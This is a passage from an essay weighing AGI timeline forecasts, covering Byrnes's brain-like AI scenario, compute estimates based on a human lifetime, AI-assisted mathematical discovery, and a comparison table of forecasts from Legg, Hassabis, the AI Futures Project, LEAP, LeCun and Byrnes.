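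Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%, defining it as a small team with fewer than 32 H100s (or the equivalent) going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. But Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, and thought people in AI safety underrate this possibility. These numbers seem more reasonable than a near-certain jump or none at all. Byrnes has a strong argument that a more efficient learner is possible, but a much weaker one that its usefulness would stay hidden until the last 30 person-years.

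Early in 2026 Byrnes also withdrew the prediction that LLMs would "plateau", because the word implies that they stop improving at everything. Chess engines keep getting better at chess, but nobody expects one to run a company. Byrnes now says that LLMs will never match people at certain things, above all at building new ideas on top of other new ideas for years without fresh human data. This claim is more careful but harder to refute, because a benchmark result would count against it only if it showed LLMs doing that. *Foom & Doom 1* contains a clearer test, since Byrnes doubts there that LLMs will ever found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help.

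### How much computing a human lifetime takes

One commenter gave a reason to expect a new design within a decade that doesn't depend on LLMs. The commenter used a rough estimate of 3 × 10²³ for the number of operations a human brain performs while growing up, which is about 32 years (a billion seconds) at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That much computing cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many more people can therefore afford to test a learning algorithm at the scale of a human life.

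But GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much computing as this estimate and was still far from human level. So if the estimate is roughly right, present systems must lack a better way of learning or better experience to learn from, rather than computing power. Cheap computing only makes it easier to search for these. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² is a fifteenth of this estimate.

A lifetime may also be the wrong period to count. The structure of a newborn's brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and an engineer without that structure might have to repeat some of the search. The commenter answered that evolution is extremely wasteful, so engineers should need much less than it did, but still gave some weight to the larger figure. The commenter's estimate was about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress with LLMs stalled. Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of a new advance within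 ten years when *T* is 9, but it covers only the advance itself.

Forecasts of this type have gone wrong before, and one bad input can be enough to throw off a detailed calculation. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined several such comparisons with biology and got a median of around 2050. Alexander now thinks that date is much too late, mainly because the only study then available of how fast algorithms improve gave far too low a figure. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had helped keep the answer respectable, but Alexander looked into this and came to doubt it.

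### Would AI find the missing idea?

Byrnes argued that a simple and immensely valuable idea can remain undiscovered just because it is hard to find. He was answering the objection that it seems odd for nobody to have found such an idea already. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in June 2025 despite a million-dollar prize and the certainty of lasting fame, even though its proof might turn out to be short and elegant.

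In November 2026 Claude proved it, with Alpöge's guidance. The analogy still shows that a valuable insight can stay hidden for a long time, in this case 167 years, but it now also suggests that AI could find one much faster than people working alone. Byrnes had predicted that LLMs would help with the search for a new design only as ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming libraries. In mathematics, they now do more than that. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including proofs about the complexity of algebraic problems and a candidate theory of quantum gravity, though it adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

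An AI can check each step of a proof in Lean, but it can test a new learning algorithm only by training something with it, and a method that works on a small problem often fails on a large one. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished, an AI searching for one would get very little feedback on its progress.

Byrnes's low estimate of computing power, however, suggests an earlier arrival. If one gaming card is enough, a company with 100,000 chips could let its AI agents test tens of thousands of versions at once. The missing design should be easier for present systems to find if it takes less computing power to train.

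Alexander's rule can be adjusted for AI that speeds up the search. If AI made the search three times as fast, three years of searching would achieve what nine do now, and the chance of success would rise from 25% to 50%. The overall forecast in the illustration would rise from 42.5% to 55%, close to the 60% for somebody who has no doubts about present methods. Human-level AI could then need a different design, as step 3 claims, and still be delayed very little. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, and describes a possible runaway loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it.

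Whether people or LLMs find the new design matters a lot for timelines. Byrnes said that it hardly matters, because the danger begins after the design is found, and he may be right about the danger.

### Where current forecasts fit

The forecasters in this table disagree partly because they are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
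| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 | No effect |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | No effect, or a short delay |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | No effect |
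| LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters | AGI: beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median of 2050 | Doesn't separate them |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI, though LeCun dislikes the term AGI | Not any time soon | Delay |
| Steven Byrnes | Brain-like AI, soon followed by superintelligence | 2030 to 2050 | Sudden arrival |

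Legg gave the 65% as a provisional estimate on 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is an easier target than most of the others because it requires the abilities of a typical person, not an expert. A machine could meet it and still be unable to do the thinking of a surgeon or a diplomat.

In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis expected AGI in "five to 10 years". By October his forecast was two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis also proposes a demanding "Einstein Test" for AGI, which asks whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. Hassabis has separately put the chance that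 one or two big ideas are missing at about 50%, which fits the new forecast only if somebody finds those ideas very soon. With *T* = 9, Alexander's rule gives a 25% chance of one such advance within three years, so Hassabis must expect the missing ideas to be smaller than the transformer, or the search to be unusually fast.

The AI Futures Project relies most directly on extrapolation. Its original model used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which required guessing what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness and now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. After two years the extra would be 8, so engineers would work nine times as fast. The medians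 in the table come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, and the August revision made them slightly earlier. A missing idea would affect such a forecast only once it slowed progress. An Automated Coder could also arrive while AI still lacked some other human ability, so the project separately forecasts an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

LeCun gives the least precise forecast. According to the trade magazine Capacity, he thinks human-level AI is not coming any time soon. In Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence quite specialised, and prefers "advanced machine intelligence". Progress at LeCun's company, AMI Labs, would be one sign of whether the delay is ending. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first product or model release is March 2028, and it gives a 21% chance that a world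 model beats the best LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. Even that would be far from human-level AI, so on this forecast LeCun's approach is unlikely to overtake LLMs before the dates Legg and Hassabis give.

The LEAP panel's median is more than 20 years later than Hassabis's forecast, partly because the panel's definition is strict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the panel states what would count, whereas the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% and before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters have changed their minds quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how experts went from doubting short timelines in 2025 to predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026.

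People with shorter timelines have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that forecasters with the best records on geopolitics had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI researchers had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. This is a good reason to give the LEAP median less weight. It is weaker evidence against LeCun or Byrnes, because both could accept all the progress since early 2025 and still expect LLMs to fall short of people in the end. However, each further year of fast progress without a new design makes it less likely that one is needed.
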